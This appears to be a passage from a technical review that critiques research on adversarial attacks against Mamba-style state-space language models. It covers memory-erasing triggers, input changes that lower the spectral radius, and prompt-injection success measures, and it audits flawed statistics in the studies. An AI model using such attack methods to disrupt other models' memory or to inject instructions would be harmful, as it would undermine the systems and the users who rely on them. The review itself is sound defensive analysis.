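The values are percentage points of accuracy. The fine-tuning runs, on models of up to about a billion parameters, compared full training at full precision with 16-bit training of small added matrices, so they varied the training method as well as the precision. Mamba stayed closest to its full-precision result in both fine-tuning comparisons.

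In the journal version of the paper, Halloran and colleagues (2025) attribute this robustness to Mamba's recurrent dynamics. The results are consistent with that explanation but do not show that recurrence is the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. A Transformer has no recurrent state in which rounding differences could grow from token to token, so comparing it with Mamba does not test the theorem. The gap of 0.04 points between Mamba and Pythia after FP16 fine-tuning corresponds to about six of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions.

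Average accuracy is also a coarse measure of divergence. It stays the same if as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A model that guesses on most questions would score about 25 per cent at either precision, whatever happened in its layers.

### The "error explosion" argument

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) reached a more worrying conclusion about Mamba from image classification in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*. They derived lower and upper bounds on the expected squared difference between a layer's outputs for a clean and a perturbed input. Each bound is a sum with one term per position. In the lower bound, each term is (C_j B_j)² multiplied by the smallest eigenvalues of the earlier transition matrices, while the upper bound uses the largest eigenvalues.

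The upper bound is correct for a fixed-parameter layer whose state has one entry and does not grow, but it can fail when the state has two entries. For example, a layer with fixed decays of 0.9 and 0.5, input weights of 1 and 1, and output weights of 1 and −1 has C B = 0, so the upper bound is zero. But changing the first input by 1 changes the second output by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

The proof also uses the same matrices for the clean and the perturbed input. This is correct for S4, whose matrices are fixed. Mamba is different because its matrices depend on the input, so a perturbation changes them, and the proof leaves out this effect.

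Qi and colleagues discuss that feature separately. They argue that Mamba's errors can explode when the step size approaches zero, because the formula for the input weight contains the inverse of Δ_t A. For a single state entry, that formula is

input weight = [(exp(Δ_t A) − 1) / (Δ_t A)] × Δ_t B_t

The inverse does become very large, but the number it multiplies becomes small at the same rate. With A = −1:

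| Step size | Fraction in square brackets | Input weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.632 B_t |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.0952 B_t |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.0010 B_t |
| 0.00001 | 0.999995 | 0.00001 B_t |

As the step size approaches zero, the fraction tends to 1 and the input weight tends to zero, so the input has less and less effect on the layer. The simpler weight in the released code does not involve the inverse. In either version, a large input weight requires a large step size.

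### Adversarial training on images

Qi and colleagues observed differences growing inside a Mamba model. They fed images to small networks pixel by pixel, as sequences of 784 to 4,096 positions, and allowed an attacker to change every pixel slightly. The networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had four layers. They used adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it. One of their methods, TRADES, also penalises differences between the model's predictions for the clean and altered versions of an image.

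After TRADES training on CIFAR-10, the difference between clean and altered features grew more than 40-fold across Mamba's recurrent component and much less in the four other designs. The ordinary linear layers and attention reduced the difference.

The 40-fold figure depends on how Qi and colleagues define the difference. They divide a mean squared difference by the size of the features, without squaring that size. A component that only multiplied all features by 41 would therefore produce a 40-fold increase without moving the clean and altered features further apart relative to their size. Their second measure, a divergence between softmax distributions, also depends on scale. Mamba's recurrent component also widens the features from 128 to 256 numbers, so the increase may not come from the state update alone.

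Mamba does not show a comparable disadvantage in final accuracy. The table gives each model's CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, at its best checkpoint. The PGD attack changes the image in repeated small steps, and AutoAttack is a stronger combination of four attacks. S4, DSS and S5 have fixed matrices, and Mega combines a simple recurrent layer with attention.

| Model | PGD, after TRADES | AutoAttack, after TRADES | AutoAttack, after PGD training |
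|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 36.0 | 30.6 | 30.9 |
| DSS | 37.4 | 32.6 | 31.7 |
| S5 | 31.3 | 26.6 | 28.9 |
| Mamba | 34.8 | 29.9 | 33.1 |
| Mega | 43.7 | 37.5 | 25.8 |

After TRADES training, Mamba was within three points of S4 and DSS, even though its internal increase was far larger. After PGD training, Mamba had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack and Mega had the lowest. This contradicts the paper's statement that Mega did best against both attacks after adversarial training.

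Qi and colleagues suggest that attention helps by rescaling the recurrent output, and they imitate this with a cheaper component. It multiplies each output by a factor computed from the output itself and adds a similarly computed correction:

new y = σ(L_1(y)) × y + σ(L_2(y))

Here L_1 and L_2 are learned linear functions and σ is a simple nonlinear function. With TRADES training, the best version raised DSS's accuracy on clean images from 65.1 to 69.4 per cent and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.6 to 37.6 per cent. But with PGD training, the same version lowered DSS's accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.7 to 28.5 per cent. Qi and colleagues tested this remedy on S4 and DSS but not on Mamba, the model in which they had found the largest increase.

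### Forecasts fed back as input

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) studies Spacetime, a state-space model that predicts the next values of a time series. Its encoder reads past values, and its decoder feeds its own predictions back as input. Without its nonlinear parts, the whole model is a single matrix, whose largest singular value determines the worst attack of a given size.

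The entries of this matrix contain powers of the transition matrices. If the encoder or the decoder without feedback has a spectral radius above 1, the error bound can grow exponentially with the length of the input. At a radius of 1.1, a change grows about 3,000-fold in 84 steps. This source of growth cannot occur in Mamba, because its transition matrices cannot have eigenvalues above 1.

Feedback can cause growth even in a decoder that is stable without it. If the decoder keeps 0.9 of its state at each step and the fed-back prediction adds 0.3, the combined factor is 1.2, and a change grows about sixfold in ten steps. Anand and Pappas show that the bound can then grow exponentially with the number of predicted values. This is a linear counterpart of a language model taking its own output as input, although a language model feeds back tokens rather than continuous numbers.

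To check the bound, Anand and Pappas trained simplified linear predictors on a noisy sine wave. The error under attack rose with both the input length and the forecast horizon, but the reported spectral radii do little to support exponential growth. In the input-length test, the encoder's radius was between 0.87 and 0.93, and the paper does not report the radius of the decoder without feedback. In the horizon test, the radius with feedback was between 0.998 and 1.003, and growth at even the highest of these rates would enlarge a change by only about 35% over 100 steps. The total error would also tend to rise with the horizon without any instability, because it includes more predicted values.

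They also attacked full Spacetime models trained to forecast one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours. In one adversarially trained model, the attack raised the average error from 46 to 225 kilowatts. The attack amounts to about 69 kilowatts per value if spread evenly over the 84 input values. The forecasts moved roughly two to three times as much as the inputs, which is far from exponential growth.

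### Directed attacks and random noise

Parmar reports what appears to be the largest amplification, an attack with 156 times the effect of random noise. Parmar calls the experiment "state injection", but the attack changed the input sequence, not the hidden state. The model was S4-lite, a four-layer stand-in for Mamba that lacks Mamba's input-dependent step sizes. Parmar does not say whether it was trained for this experiment.

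| Largest allowed input change | Effect of the attack divided by effect of random noise |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 156 |
| 0.01 | 11.1 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 |
| 0.05 | 13.4 |

These ratios compare two ways of choosing a disturbance, so they do not show whether either disturbance grew. In the earlier calculation, a stable layer with a decay of 0.98 gave a ratio of about ten, so ratios of 11 to 16 are not evidence of instability.

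The figure of 156 is harder to explain. For very small changes, a smooth model responds almost linearly, so halving the allowed change should roughly halve both effects and leave their ratio about the same. The random noise may have had almost no effect at the smallest setting, but this can't be checked because the table has the word "measured" where the size of the attack's effect should be.

Parmar also reports that penalising slow state decay reduced the attack's effect to zero at every setting and gave a ratio of 1. If the effect was exactly zero, the ratio should be zero or undefined. A model whose output does not respond to a directed input change may have stopped using its input, and Parmar gives no task accuracy that would rule this out.

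A second pilot did use a trained model, again S4-lite, on 1,000 artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. Parmar counted the share of positions at which the hidden state moved by more than a tenth of its maximum size. Changing 50 letters chosen to cause the most disruption affected 52 per cent of positions, compared with 9 per cent for 50 random letters. With three changed letters, the shares were 5.6 and 2.8 per cent. The choice of letters therefore matters, but the larger effect came from changing a quarter of each sequence, which is not a small perturbation.

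Neither pilot measured Parmar's amplification ratio, which is how much a change to the state alters the output. According to the paper, the stand-in model did not give the necessary access to its states. But a later table lists a ratio of 8.43 as the baseline without a defence.

### Which results apply to language models

The proof that a change to the state cannot grow within its own layer applies directly to language models built on Mamba or Mamba-2, and to those with delta-rule layers that have unit keys and bounded gates. It does not limit growth in the layers above, or after the model generates a different token.

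Only Halloran and colleagues experimented on pretrained language models, and they tested the effects of rounding and fine-tuning, not of perturbations chosen by an attacker. Their paper lists adversarial robustness as future work. Qi and colleagues changed every pixel slightly, which an attacker who can only replace tokens cannot do. Spacetime's transition matrices can also have eigenvalues that Mamba's cannot. The unusually large outputs that Le Mercier and colleagues found in Mamba's middle layers are more relevant here, but a trigger of several tokens is a large change to the input.

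A direct test would be to make a small change to the state or input of a pretrained language model and follow the difference through its layers. Parmar planned to measure amplification in Mamba models with 130 and 370 million parameters on 500 passages of 512 tokens each, with GPT-2 as a comparison, but lists all results as pending.

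## Which quantities measure collapse, and what does each miss?

Researchers look for collapse in the matrices that multiply the hidden state, in the state itself, and in the model's answers. These measurements can conflict. A model may answer correctly after one layer has lost information, because another layer still holds it. The model may also answer incorrectly even though every layer has kept the necessary information.

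### The spectral radius

The spectral radius of a transition matrix A_t with eigenvalues λ_i is

ρ(A_t) = max |λ_i|

The spectral radius of Mamba's diagonal matrices is their largest entry, so finding it takes one pass over the entries. For a general d × d matrix, computing all the eigenvalues takes on the order of d³ operations.

Bonetto estimates the radius with the power method, which takes less computation. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix, rescaling it to length one each time. The vector turns towards the slowest-fading direction, and the factor by which the matrix scales it approaches the radius. Bonetto stops after three multiplications, which is too few when two eigenvalues are close together. For a diagonal matrix with entries 0.99 and 0.9, and a starting vector with equal parts of both, the estimate is 0.958. At that rate, the slowest-fading content would halve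 in 16 tokens, when it actually takes 69.

Bonetto reports a mean error of 0.003 for this estimate in one place and about 0.0000015 in another. With two eigenvalues and equal starting parts, the second figure would require the smaller eigenvalue to be about a ninth of the larger. Mamba doesn't need the estimate because its eigenvalues are already on the diagonal.

A related quantity, the spectral abscissa, is the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the learned matrix A, before the step size is applied. If A has eigenvalues −1 and −4, the abscissa is −1, and a step size of 0.02 gives a spectral radius of e^(−0.02), or about 0.98. *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention* (Honarpisheh, Bozdag and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the abscissa affects a model's stability during training and its ability to generalise. The abscissa depends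 only on the weights, so input text cannot change it and it cannot be used to detect a trigger.

### Why the radius of single tokens can mislead

Averaging the radius over a text hides short, severe losses. Take a state with a single entry and two stretches of ten tokens:

| Decay factors | Mean | Share kept after ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ten of 0.9 | 0.9 | 35% |
| nine of 1 and one of 0 | 0.9 | 0% |

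Mamba's factors lie strictly between 0 and 1, but nine factors of 0.999 and one of 0.01 come close to the second row. Their mean is 0.90, but their product is about 0.01, so they keep only about 1 per cent.

The same problem affects the attack that Bonetto defines, which minimises the sum of the radii. Five radii of 0.5 and five of 1 sum to 7.5 and keep 3.1 per cent of the state. Nine radii of 1 and one of 0.001 sum to 9.001 but keep only 0.1 per cent. An attacker who minimises the sum would therefore prefer the less damaging text. Minimising the sum of the logarithms of the radii would avoid this, because that sum is the logarithm of the share kept.

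Taking the maximum over channels hides losses elsewhere in the layer. In the Mamba model with 130 million parameters, each layer has 1,536 channels with 16 state entries each, or 24,576 decay factors per token. If one factor stays at 0.99 and all the others fall to 0.01, the layer's spectral radius is still 0.99. Bonetto's formulas treat the state as 16 numbers, which is the state of one channel, so a figure for a whole layer depends on whether the experimenter takes the maximum or the average over its channels.

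The slowest channel can also change from token to token. Consider

D_1 = [1, 0; 0, 0] and D_2 = [0, 0; 0, 1]

Two transition matrices can each have a spectral radius of 1 and still have a product of zero, because the first token erases one half of the state and the second erases the other. DeltaNet can erase its state this way even though its spectral radius is 1 at every token. If β_t = 1 and each key has length one and 128 dimensions, 128 tokens with mutually orthogonal keys erase everything the layer stored before them.

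For diagonal matrices, the product of the single-token radii is at least an upper limit on the share kept. Without that restriction, even this limit fails, as the growing product of M_1 and M_2 showed earlier. A more extreme pair is

N_1 = [0, 2; 0, 0] and N_2 = [0, 0; 2, 0]

N_1 and N_2 both have a spectral radius of 0, which looks like complete collapse, and applying either one twice does erase the state. But their product N_1 N_2 is [4, 0; 0, 0], which has a spectral radius of 4. The largest singular value, or greatest stretch, is 2 for each matrix, so the product can stretch a state by at most 2 × 2 = 4. The largest singular value is therefore a safer measure than the spectral radius for non-diagonal layers.

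### The retention product

These problems disappear if one multiplies the matrices first and examines the result. The retention from token s to token t is

R = A_t A_(t−1) … A_(s+1)

In Mamba, the retention of a state entry with learned value a is

exp(a × (Δ_(s+1) + … + Δ_t))

so the measurement only needs a running total of the step sizes in each channel. For dense matrices, each new token costs on the order of d³ operations. A delta-rule layer needs only about d², because its matrix differs from a scaled identity or diagonal matrix by a single product of two vectors. The average logarithm of retention per token, taken over an endless text, is the Lyapunov exponent.

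Retention is the most direct measure of erasure within a layer, but a single number can again reflect only the slowest channel. If retention ranges from nearly 0 to 87 per cent across channels, the largest value is a poor guide to the rest, and a median or the full distribution is more informative.

Retention also describes only one layer, and a higher layer may already have stored the relevant information from the passage before a trigger arrives. Low retention does not by itself make information unrecoverable. If a state shrinks to 1 per cent of its size and nothing new enters, multiplying its output by 100 would recover the content almost perfectly. The old content becomes hard to recover when later tokens add much larger contributions, so one also needs to know their size.

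### The controllability Gramian

Bonetto measures the possible size of new content with the controllability Gramian, a matrix from control theory. For a layer that uses the same A and B at every token, it is

W = BBᵀ + A BBᵀ Aᵀ + A² BBᵀ (Aᵀ)² + …

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Suppose the state starts at zero and the squares of all the inputs add up to at most 1. The square root of W's largest eigenvalue is then the largest size the state can approach. With a single state entry, decay a and input weight b, the sum is

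W = b² / (1 − a²)

With b = 1, this is 25.3 for a decay of 0.98 and 1.11 for a decay of 0.32. A layer whose state decays quickly cannot build up a large state from many small inputs.

Bonetto gives an operation count of d³ for a general matrix and d for a diagonal one, but d operations are only enough to compute the diagonal of W. Even if A is diagonal, W has an entry b_i b_j / (1 − a_i a_j) for every pair of state entries, and its largest eigenvalue depends on all of them. With decays of 0.9 and 0.5 and input weights of 1, the largest diagonal entry is 5.26, but the largest eigenvalue is 5.98. For a state with 16 entries, computing all of W adds a trivial amount of work.

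A more serious limitation is that Mamba changes A and B at every token, so no single Gramian W describes a text. W can also have low rank without any collapse. Bonetto writes that W loses rank when the spectral radius is small, meaning that inputs can no longer reach some directions of the state. But in a Mamba-2 head, all entries decay at the same rate α, so for a fixed input weight B, W is BBᵀ / (1 − α²), which has rank one even when α is 0.999. In practice, Mamba-2 reaches other directions by changing B from token to token, which a Gramian with fixed B leaves out.

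### The effective memory horizon

The effective memory horizon estimates how many tokens old information survives, given both forgetting and new content. Bonetto derives it for a layer with a fixed transition matrix A. After t tokens, the state is the sum of A^t h_0, which is what remains of the old state h_0, and everything added since.

The remainder has a size of at most κ ρ^t |h_0|. Here κ is the conditioning of the matrix of eigenvectors: its largest singular value divided by its smallest. It is 1 for a diagonal matrix and grows as the eigenvectors approach the same direction. Bonetto takes √w as the largest possible size of the new content, where w is the largest eigenvalue of the Gramian. The old content counts as lost once it is smaller than a tolerance ε times the new content. Setting the two equal gives

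κ ρ^t |h_0| = ε √w

and solving for t gives the horizon:

H = log(κ |h_0| / (ε √w)) / log(1/ρ)

Bonetto reports a horizon of 1.17 million tokens for a radius of 0.98 and a conditioning of 3, which falls to 45 tokens at a radius of 0.32. The formula does not give these numbers. The following table sets the tolerance to 10^−5, the value Bonetto uses in a neighbouring calculation, and |h_0|/√w, the ratio of the old state to the largest new content, to 1.

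| | Radius 0.98 | Radius 0.32 | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Bonetto | 1,170,000 | 45 | 26,000 |
| Formula, conditioning 3 | 624 | 11 | 56 |
| Formula, conditioning 1 | 570 | 10 | 56 |

The last row is the right one for Mamba because Mamba's matrices are diagonal. Bonetto notes elsewhere in the same paper that the conditioning is 1 in that case.

Changing the constants does not make the reported horizons fit radii of 0.98 and 0.32. If the constants are the same at both radii, they cancel, and the horizons must differ by a factor of log(1/0.32)/log(1/0.98), or 56. If the Gramian changes with the radius, this factor falls to about 49 for a single entry with b = 1 and an old state of size 1. A horizon of 1.17 million tokens at a radius of 0.98 would require an old state about 10^10,260 times as large as the new content. With the constants in the table's second row,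 the reported horizons would fit radii of about 0.99999 and 0.76.

The figure of 1.17 million also conflicts with another number in the paper. For a radius of 0.99, Bonetto calculates a horizon of about 1,150 tokens, which is correct for a conditioning of 1. Bonetto also states, correctly, that lowering the radius from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the horizon. That would give about 575 tokens at 0.98, roughly 1/2,000 of the reported value.

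Bonetto tested recall over distances of 10 to 1,000 tokens and explained the gap between 1,000 and 1.17 million by calling the bound a loose upper limit. A horizon of about 600 tokens falls inside the tested range, so those experiments could in principle check it. In the formula, the horizon shrinks smoothly as the radius falls, halving between 0.99 and 0.98 and again between 0.98 and 0.96, so no particular radius marks a sudden loss of memory.

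The derivation also has problems, although they affect the numbers much less. Bonetto limits each input to a size of 1, but the Gramian applies only when the squares of all the inputs sum to at most 1. With a decay of 0.98 and an input of 1 at every token, the state approaches 50 and its square approaches 2,500, about a hundred times the Gramian's 25. For an old state of size 1 and a conditioning of 1, correcting the mismatch shortens the horizon from 490 to 376 tokens.

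In some texts, old content can also stand out for longer than the horizon Bonetto describes. The horizon is based on comparing old content with the largest possible new content, so old content stands out for longer when later inputs are weaker. With no later input, the old content is the only thing in the state and never becomes too faint by this criterion.

In a selective model, the horizon also depends on the text, because the step sizes do. For one state entry with A = −1, new content as large as the old state was, and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon ends when the step sizes add up to 4.6. That takes 230 tokens at a step size of 0.02, or one token at a step size of 4.6.

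### Cosine similarity between states

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of their entries. Le Mercier and colleagues used it to compare the first layer's states with and without a passage before the trigger. This requires two runs of the layer and knowledge of where the trigger starts, so it suits laboratory tests better than the monitoring of unknown text.

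Cosine similarity can be high even when the state distinguishes passages. For example, if one passage leaves the state (10, 1) and another leaves (10, −1), the second number identifies the passage, but the similarity is 0.98 because both states share a large first number. A useful baseline would be the similarity between states after different passages without a trigger.

Le Mercier and colleagues also applied the formula to different vectors in different searches. The simple search, which reached 0.997, compared hidden states, while the more powerful one, which exceeded 0.998, compared the outputs of the first layer's whole block. Mamba multiplies the recurrent output by a gate computed from the current token, and the last token is the same in both texts, so some of the similarity between the outputs comes from this shared gate. The output also contains only what C_t extracts from the state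 at that token, so different states can give the same output.

A more direct test would compare two passages, P and Q, followed by the same trigger T:

|h(P, T) − h(Q, T)| / |h(P) − h(Q)|

This is the share of the difference between the passages that survives the trigger. In the earlier worked example, where the passages left states of +1 and −1, it is about 0.00001. In the first layer, it measures retention for that particular difference, apart from a small effect of the convolution, which mixes the last few tokens.

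### The size of a layer's output

The output norm is the length of the vector that a layer passes on:

|o| = √(o_1² + o_2² + … )

Le Mercier and colleagues measure the norm at the first token after the trigger. Computing it takes one sum per layer during a normal run and requires no clean copy of the text. Each layer needs its own baseline because the norm grows with depth even in harmless text. In their Mamba model without a trigger, it rises from 9.5 in layer 29 to 15.6 in layer 37.

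The norm measures the size of a layer's output but not its direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, so a layer can replace one with the other without changing the norm. A large norm also does not necessarily mean that information has been lost. The hand-written trigger that produced the largest norm in layer 29 (12.1) lowered accuracy only from 61.5 to 59.7 per cent.

### Parmar's two measures

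Parmar uses the name "state integrity violation" for the share of disturbed positions in the experiment on artificial DNA. For a threshold τ, the formula is

StIV = (number of steps with |h_t(attacked) − h_t(clean)| > τ) / (T + 1)

The total is T + 1 because the count includes the initial state. The measure requires two runs and access to the state at every step. The two texts must also align position by position, as they do when an attacker only replaces tokens. Inserting a trigger shifts every later token, so the experimenter would have to match the positions or add filler to the clean text.

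StIV counts steps, so it does not measure the size or timing of a change. If an attack moves the state just past the threshold throughout a 1,000-token text, StIV is about 1. If it replaces the whole state for only the last 50 tokens, StIV is 0.05, even though the question may come at the end. StIV also counts harmless changes as violations. Replacing one passage with another, for example, should change the state of a model that stores the passage.

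With 30 changed letters and Parmar's usual threshold, StIV was 6.1 times as large under the chosen changes as under random ones. Halving the threshold gave a ratio of 6.4, and doubling it gave 5.7. The ratio therefore changes fairly little with the threshold, although the StIV values themselves may change more.

The published values do not seem to follow the formula. Each test condition had 360 sequences, and all twelve StIV values in the results table match a multiple of 1/360 rounded to three decimals. Only about 36 per cent of three-decimal numbers do, and an average of shares over some 200 steps would match only by chance. The confidence intervals are also roughly as wide as expected for a yes-or-no result per sequence. The 52 per cent reported for 50 changed letters is therefore probably the share of sequences that the attack disturbed, not the share of positions, unless each sequence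 exceeded the threshold at every step or at none.

Parmar's amplification ratio divides the average change in the output at a later step T by the average size of a change made directly to the hidden state:

X = mean |change in output at T| / mean |change in state|

The averages cover many directions of change, so the measurement requires write access to the state and many repeated runs. Parmar calls a model critically amplifying if X exceeds 2 for changes of at most 1 per cent of the feature scale.

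The average ratio can miss a direction in which the model strongly amplifies changes. Suppose a state has 10,000 entries, and the model multiplies changes in one direction by 50 and removes changes perpendicular to it. Only a small part of a random change lies in that direction, so the average ratio is about 0.4. The threshold of 2 is also partly arbitrary, because multiplying all outputs by 10 multiplies the ratio by 10.

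A low ratio is ambiguous evidence of spectral collapse. A layer that erases everything has a ratio close to 0 because it also erases any change to its state. The ratio is equally low in a layer that keeps its memory but does not use it for the current output. The ratio measures perturbation growth and cannot distinguish robustness from forgetting without a memory test.

### Accuracy and the clipped Heidke skill score

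Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. It requires no access to the model's internals, only enough questions, and it captures the loss that users would notice. But guessing already gives 50 per cent on true-or-false questions. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore use the clipped Heidke skill score:

CHSS = max(0, (accuracy − g) / (1 − g))

where g is the accuracy of guessing. With g = 0.5, an accuracy of 75 per cent gives a score of 0.5, and one of 60 per cent gives 0.2.

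Clipping gives every accuracy at or below chance a score of 0, which helped to hide the decoding error that reduced one trigger's score to zero. The program cut off the first letter of all 960 of Mamba's answers, and a strict match counted them as wrong, so accuracy was 0. Guessing would have got about half of them right, but the clipped score is 0 in both cases. Without clipping, the score would have been −1, a clear warning of an error. The same fault later affected an automated search for harmful triggers, in which 38 of the 146 triggers tested on Mamba had accuracy below 5 per cent for this reason alone.

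Clipping also raises averages. If a model that only guesses gets 45 per cent on one set of questions and 55 per cent on another, its clipped scores are 0 and 0.1, which average 0.05 although the model has no skill.

The score also depends on how invalid answers are counted. Le Mercier and colleagues define accuracy as correct answers divided by valid ones, but elsewhere say that they count invalid answers as incorrect by default. If a model gives 60 correct, 20 incorrect and 20 invalid answers, its accuracy is 75 per cent and its score is 0.5 under the first rule, compared with 60 per cent and 0.2 under the second.

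Small differences in score may be due to chance. Each combination of trigger and prompt version had 240 answers. At an accuracy of 60 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 6 percentage points. That is 0.12 on the skill score, more than half of the score. Comparisons on the same questions can be more precise, but the two questions about each passage are not fully independent.

Neither accuracy nor the skill score shows why a model made an error. The model may have lost the passage, kept it but obeyed an instruction in the trigger to ignore it, or started to answer "true" to everything. Testing triggers without such an instruction, and measuring retention on the same text, would help separate these explanations.

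### Attack success

Bonetto counts an attack on memory as effective if it lowers accuracy by more than 20 per cent. A model that starts at 60 per cent accuracy would have to fall below 48 per cent if the threshold is relative, or below 40 per cent if it is in percentage points. Any such cut-off also classifies two nearly equal losses differently when one is just above it and the other just below.

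Le Mercier and colleagues use a different measure, the attack success value, for prompt injections, in which an attacker adds an instruction to make the model perform another task. The value is the model's average score on the attacker's task:

ASV = mean score on the injected task

The value depends on both obedience and ability. It is 0.6 for a model that always obeys but solves the injected task 60 per cent of the time, and also for one that obeys 60 per cent of the time and solves the task perfectly when it does, if its other answers score nothing.

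A high value can occur without any forgetting, because the injected task and its data come after the trigger, and models without recurrent layers also follow injected instructions. Le Mercier and colleagues compare injections with and without a trigger-like prefix to isolate the trigger's contribution. Even if the prefix raises the value, the cause could be a more persuasive prompt instead of a damaged state.

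### The measures compared

| Measure | Formula | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | max \|λ_i\| | One pass over a diagonal matrix; about d³ for a dense one | Brief losses, faster channels and, without diagonal matrices, growth across tokens |
| Retention product | A_t … A_(s+1) | Running sum of step sizes in Mamba | New content and copies in other layers |
| Controllability Gramian | sum of A^k BBᵀ (Aᵀ)^k | About d³ for a dense matrix | Changes in A and B between tokens |
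| Memory horizon | log(κ\|h_0\|/(ε√w)) / log(1/ρ) | Radius, conditioning and Gramian | Varying step sizes and the actual size of later inputs |
| Cosine similarity | u·v / (\|u\|\|v\|) | Two runs with a known trigger | Small entries that carry the information |
| Output norm | √(sum of o_i²) | One sum per layer | Content of the output |
| State integrity violation | share of steps with a change above τ | Two aligned runs with all states | Size, timing and harmlessness of the change |
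| Amplification ratio | output change / state change | Many runs with edited states | Rare directions, and forgetting that looks like robustness |
| Accuracy | correct answers / all answers | Many test questions | Cause of the errors |
| Clipped Heidke skill score | max(0, (accuracy − g)/(1 − g)) | Same as accuracy | Everything below chance, including evaluation faults |
| Attack success value | mean score on the injected task | Many injected prompts | Whether the model forgot anything |

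## What happened when the spectral radius was measured under attack?

Bonetto's experiments are the main direct evidence for spectral collapse, because they measured both the spectral radius and the accuracy of a model processing adversarial text. Most of them used Mamba-130M, a pretrained 24-layer model with 130 million parameters. The reported effects are very large, but some contradict each other, and several scores are implausibly high for such a small model. No other group appears to have replicated the experiments.

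### Recall without an attack

Bonetto first tested associative recall. Each prompt contained five key-value pairs, then 10 to 1,000 random tokens, and finally a question about one of the keys. Across 500 prompts, accuracy rose with the spectral radius (correlation 0.49, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.56).

| Spectral radius | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|
| below 0.85 | below 30% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 50% to 80% |
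| 0.95 or more | above 80% |

Bonetto interprets this pattern as a sudden transition near 0.90.

A correlation of 0.49 means that a straight line explains 24 per cent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.24). But Bonetto also reports that a linear regression on the mean radius and two other spectral measures explains only 2 per cent (R² = 0.0195). Adding predictors cannot lower the R² of a least-squares fit to the same data, so the two analyses must use different data or predict different outcomes.

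Bonetto explains the low figure by the shape of the relation, arguing that a step produces a near-zero linear R² by construction. This is not generally true. If the radii are spread evenly and accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, with a share p of the prompts above it, then

R² = 3p(1 − p)

A step in the middle gives an R² of 0.75. For R² to be 0.0195, fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts would have to lie on one side of the step. Random errors lower R², but not enough. If accuracy is 30 per cent below a central step and 80 per cent above it, R² is about 0.19 and the correlation is about 0.43. A noisy step therefore fits the reported correlation quite well, but not the regression's R² of 0.0195.

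A single threshold is also hard to reconcile with the range of distances. A decay factor of 0.95 leaves 60 per cent of the old content after 10 tokens but only 0.6 per cent after 100, so recall over longer distances should need a larger radius. Accuracy above 80 per cent at a radius of 0.95 would be surprising for the longest prompts, unless the reported radius is an average over channels and some of them decay much more slowly. Distance could also account for part of the correlation if longer prompts had lower radii. Calculating the correlation separately for each distance would test this.

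Recall can also fail when the radius is high, because a fixed-size state can hold only so many facts. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) uses a model's dimensions to predict how many facts it can recall accurately and how large a vocabulary they can come from. The predictions closely matched experiments on synthetic recall tasks. The theory covers a simplified, linear version of Mamba, but pretrained Mamba-2 models followed the same general trends.

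### The attack on four tasks

In the main experiment, the attacker had full access to the model's weights and altered text to lower the spectral radius. Bonetto reports large drops in performance on associative recall and on three established benchmarks: LongBench (questions about long documents), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and HumanEval (short Python programming tasks).

| Task | Prompts | Radius, normal → attacked | Accuracy, normal → attacked | Loss in points |
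|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall | 500 | 0.98 → 0.32 | 72.3% → 19.8% | 52.5 |
| LongBench | 200 | 0.96 → 0.35 | 68.4% → 23.1% | 45.3 |
| GSM8K | 350 | 0.97 → 0.33 | 61.3% → 18.7% | 42.6 |
| HumanEval | 100 | 0.95 → 0.31 | 48.0% → 12.0% | 36.0 |

It is unclear which task the first row describes. Bonetto attributes the same two accuracies to associative recall in one place and elsewhere to chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to reason in steps.

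If the task was associative recall, the remaining accuracy of 19.8 per cent is higher than a radius of 0.32 would suggest. At that radius, about 0.001 per cent of the old state survives ten tokens, the shortest distance tested. A model that had lost all five pairs would have to guess from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and would almost always be wrong. If it remembered the five values but not which key each belonged to, it would be right about 20 per cent of the time. The attack may therefore have left much of the memory intact, perhaps in slower channels.

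The position of the attack text matters too. Bonetto describes the starting text as a harmless prefix of 5 to 10 tokens. A prefix placed before the facts could erase them only indirectly, by changing the step sizes of later tokens in the higher layers, because the model has not yet processed the facts when it reaches the prefix. If the attack instead rewrites the facts or the question in the prompt, accuracy could fall simply because the necessary text is gone. Le Mercier and colleagues avoided both problems by leaving the passage intact and placing the trigger after it.

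The tokens in a short prefix also cannot by themselves account for the reported fall in average radius on LongBench from 0.96 to 0.35. The documents have 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, so even ten tokens with a radius of zero would lower the average by at most 0.002. Either the average covers only the attack text, the attack changed most of the document, or the prefix changed how the model processed thousands of later tokens.

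The error margins and test statistics also contain mistakes. Bonetto labels the margins as 95 per cent confidence intervals, but most match one standard error, which is about half as wide. For HumanEval, the reported margin is 5.0 points, while the 95 per cent margin for 48 correct answers out of 100 is 9.8. For GSM8K, the accuracies and margins fit 150 problems, not the stated 350. Bonetto also reports a t statistic of 18.5 for HumanEval, which measures the difference relative to its uncertainty. With 100 problems, a fall from 48 to 12 per cent can give at most about 7.5, and treating three repetitions as independent would raise this only to about 13. A loss of 36 points would still be statistically significant, but the mistakes make the table less trustworthy.

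### Scores that are too high for the model

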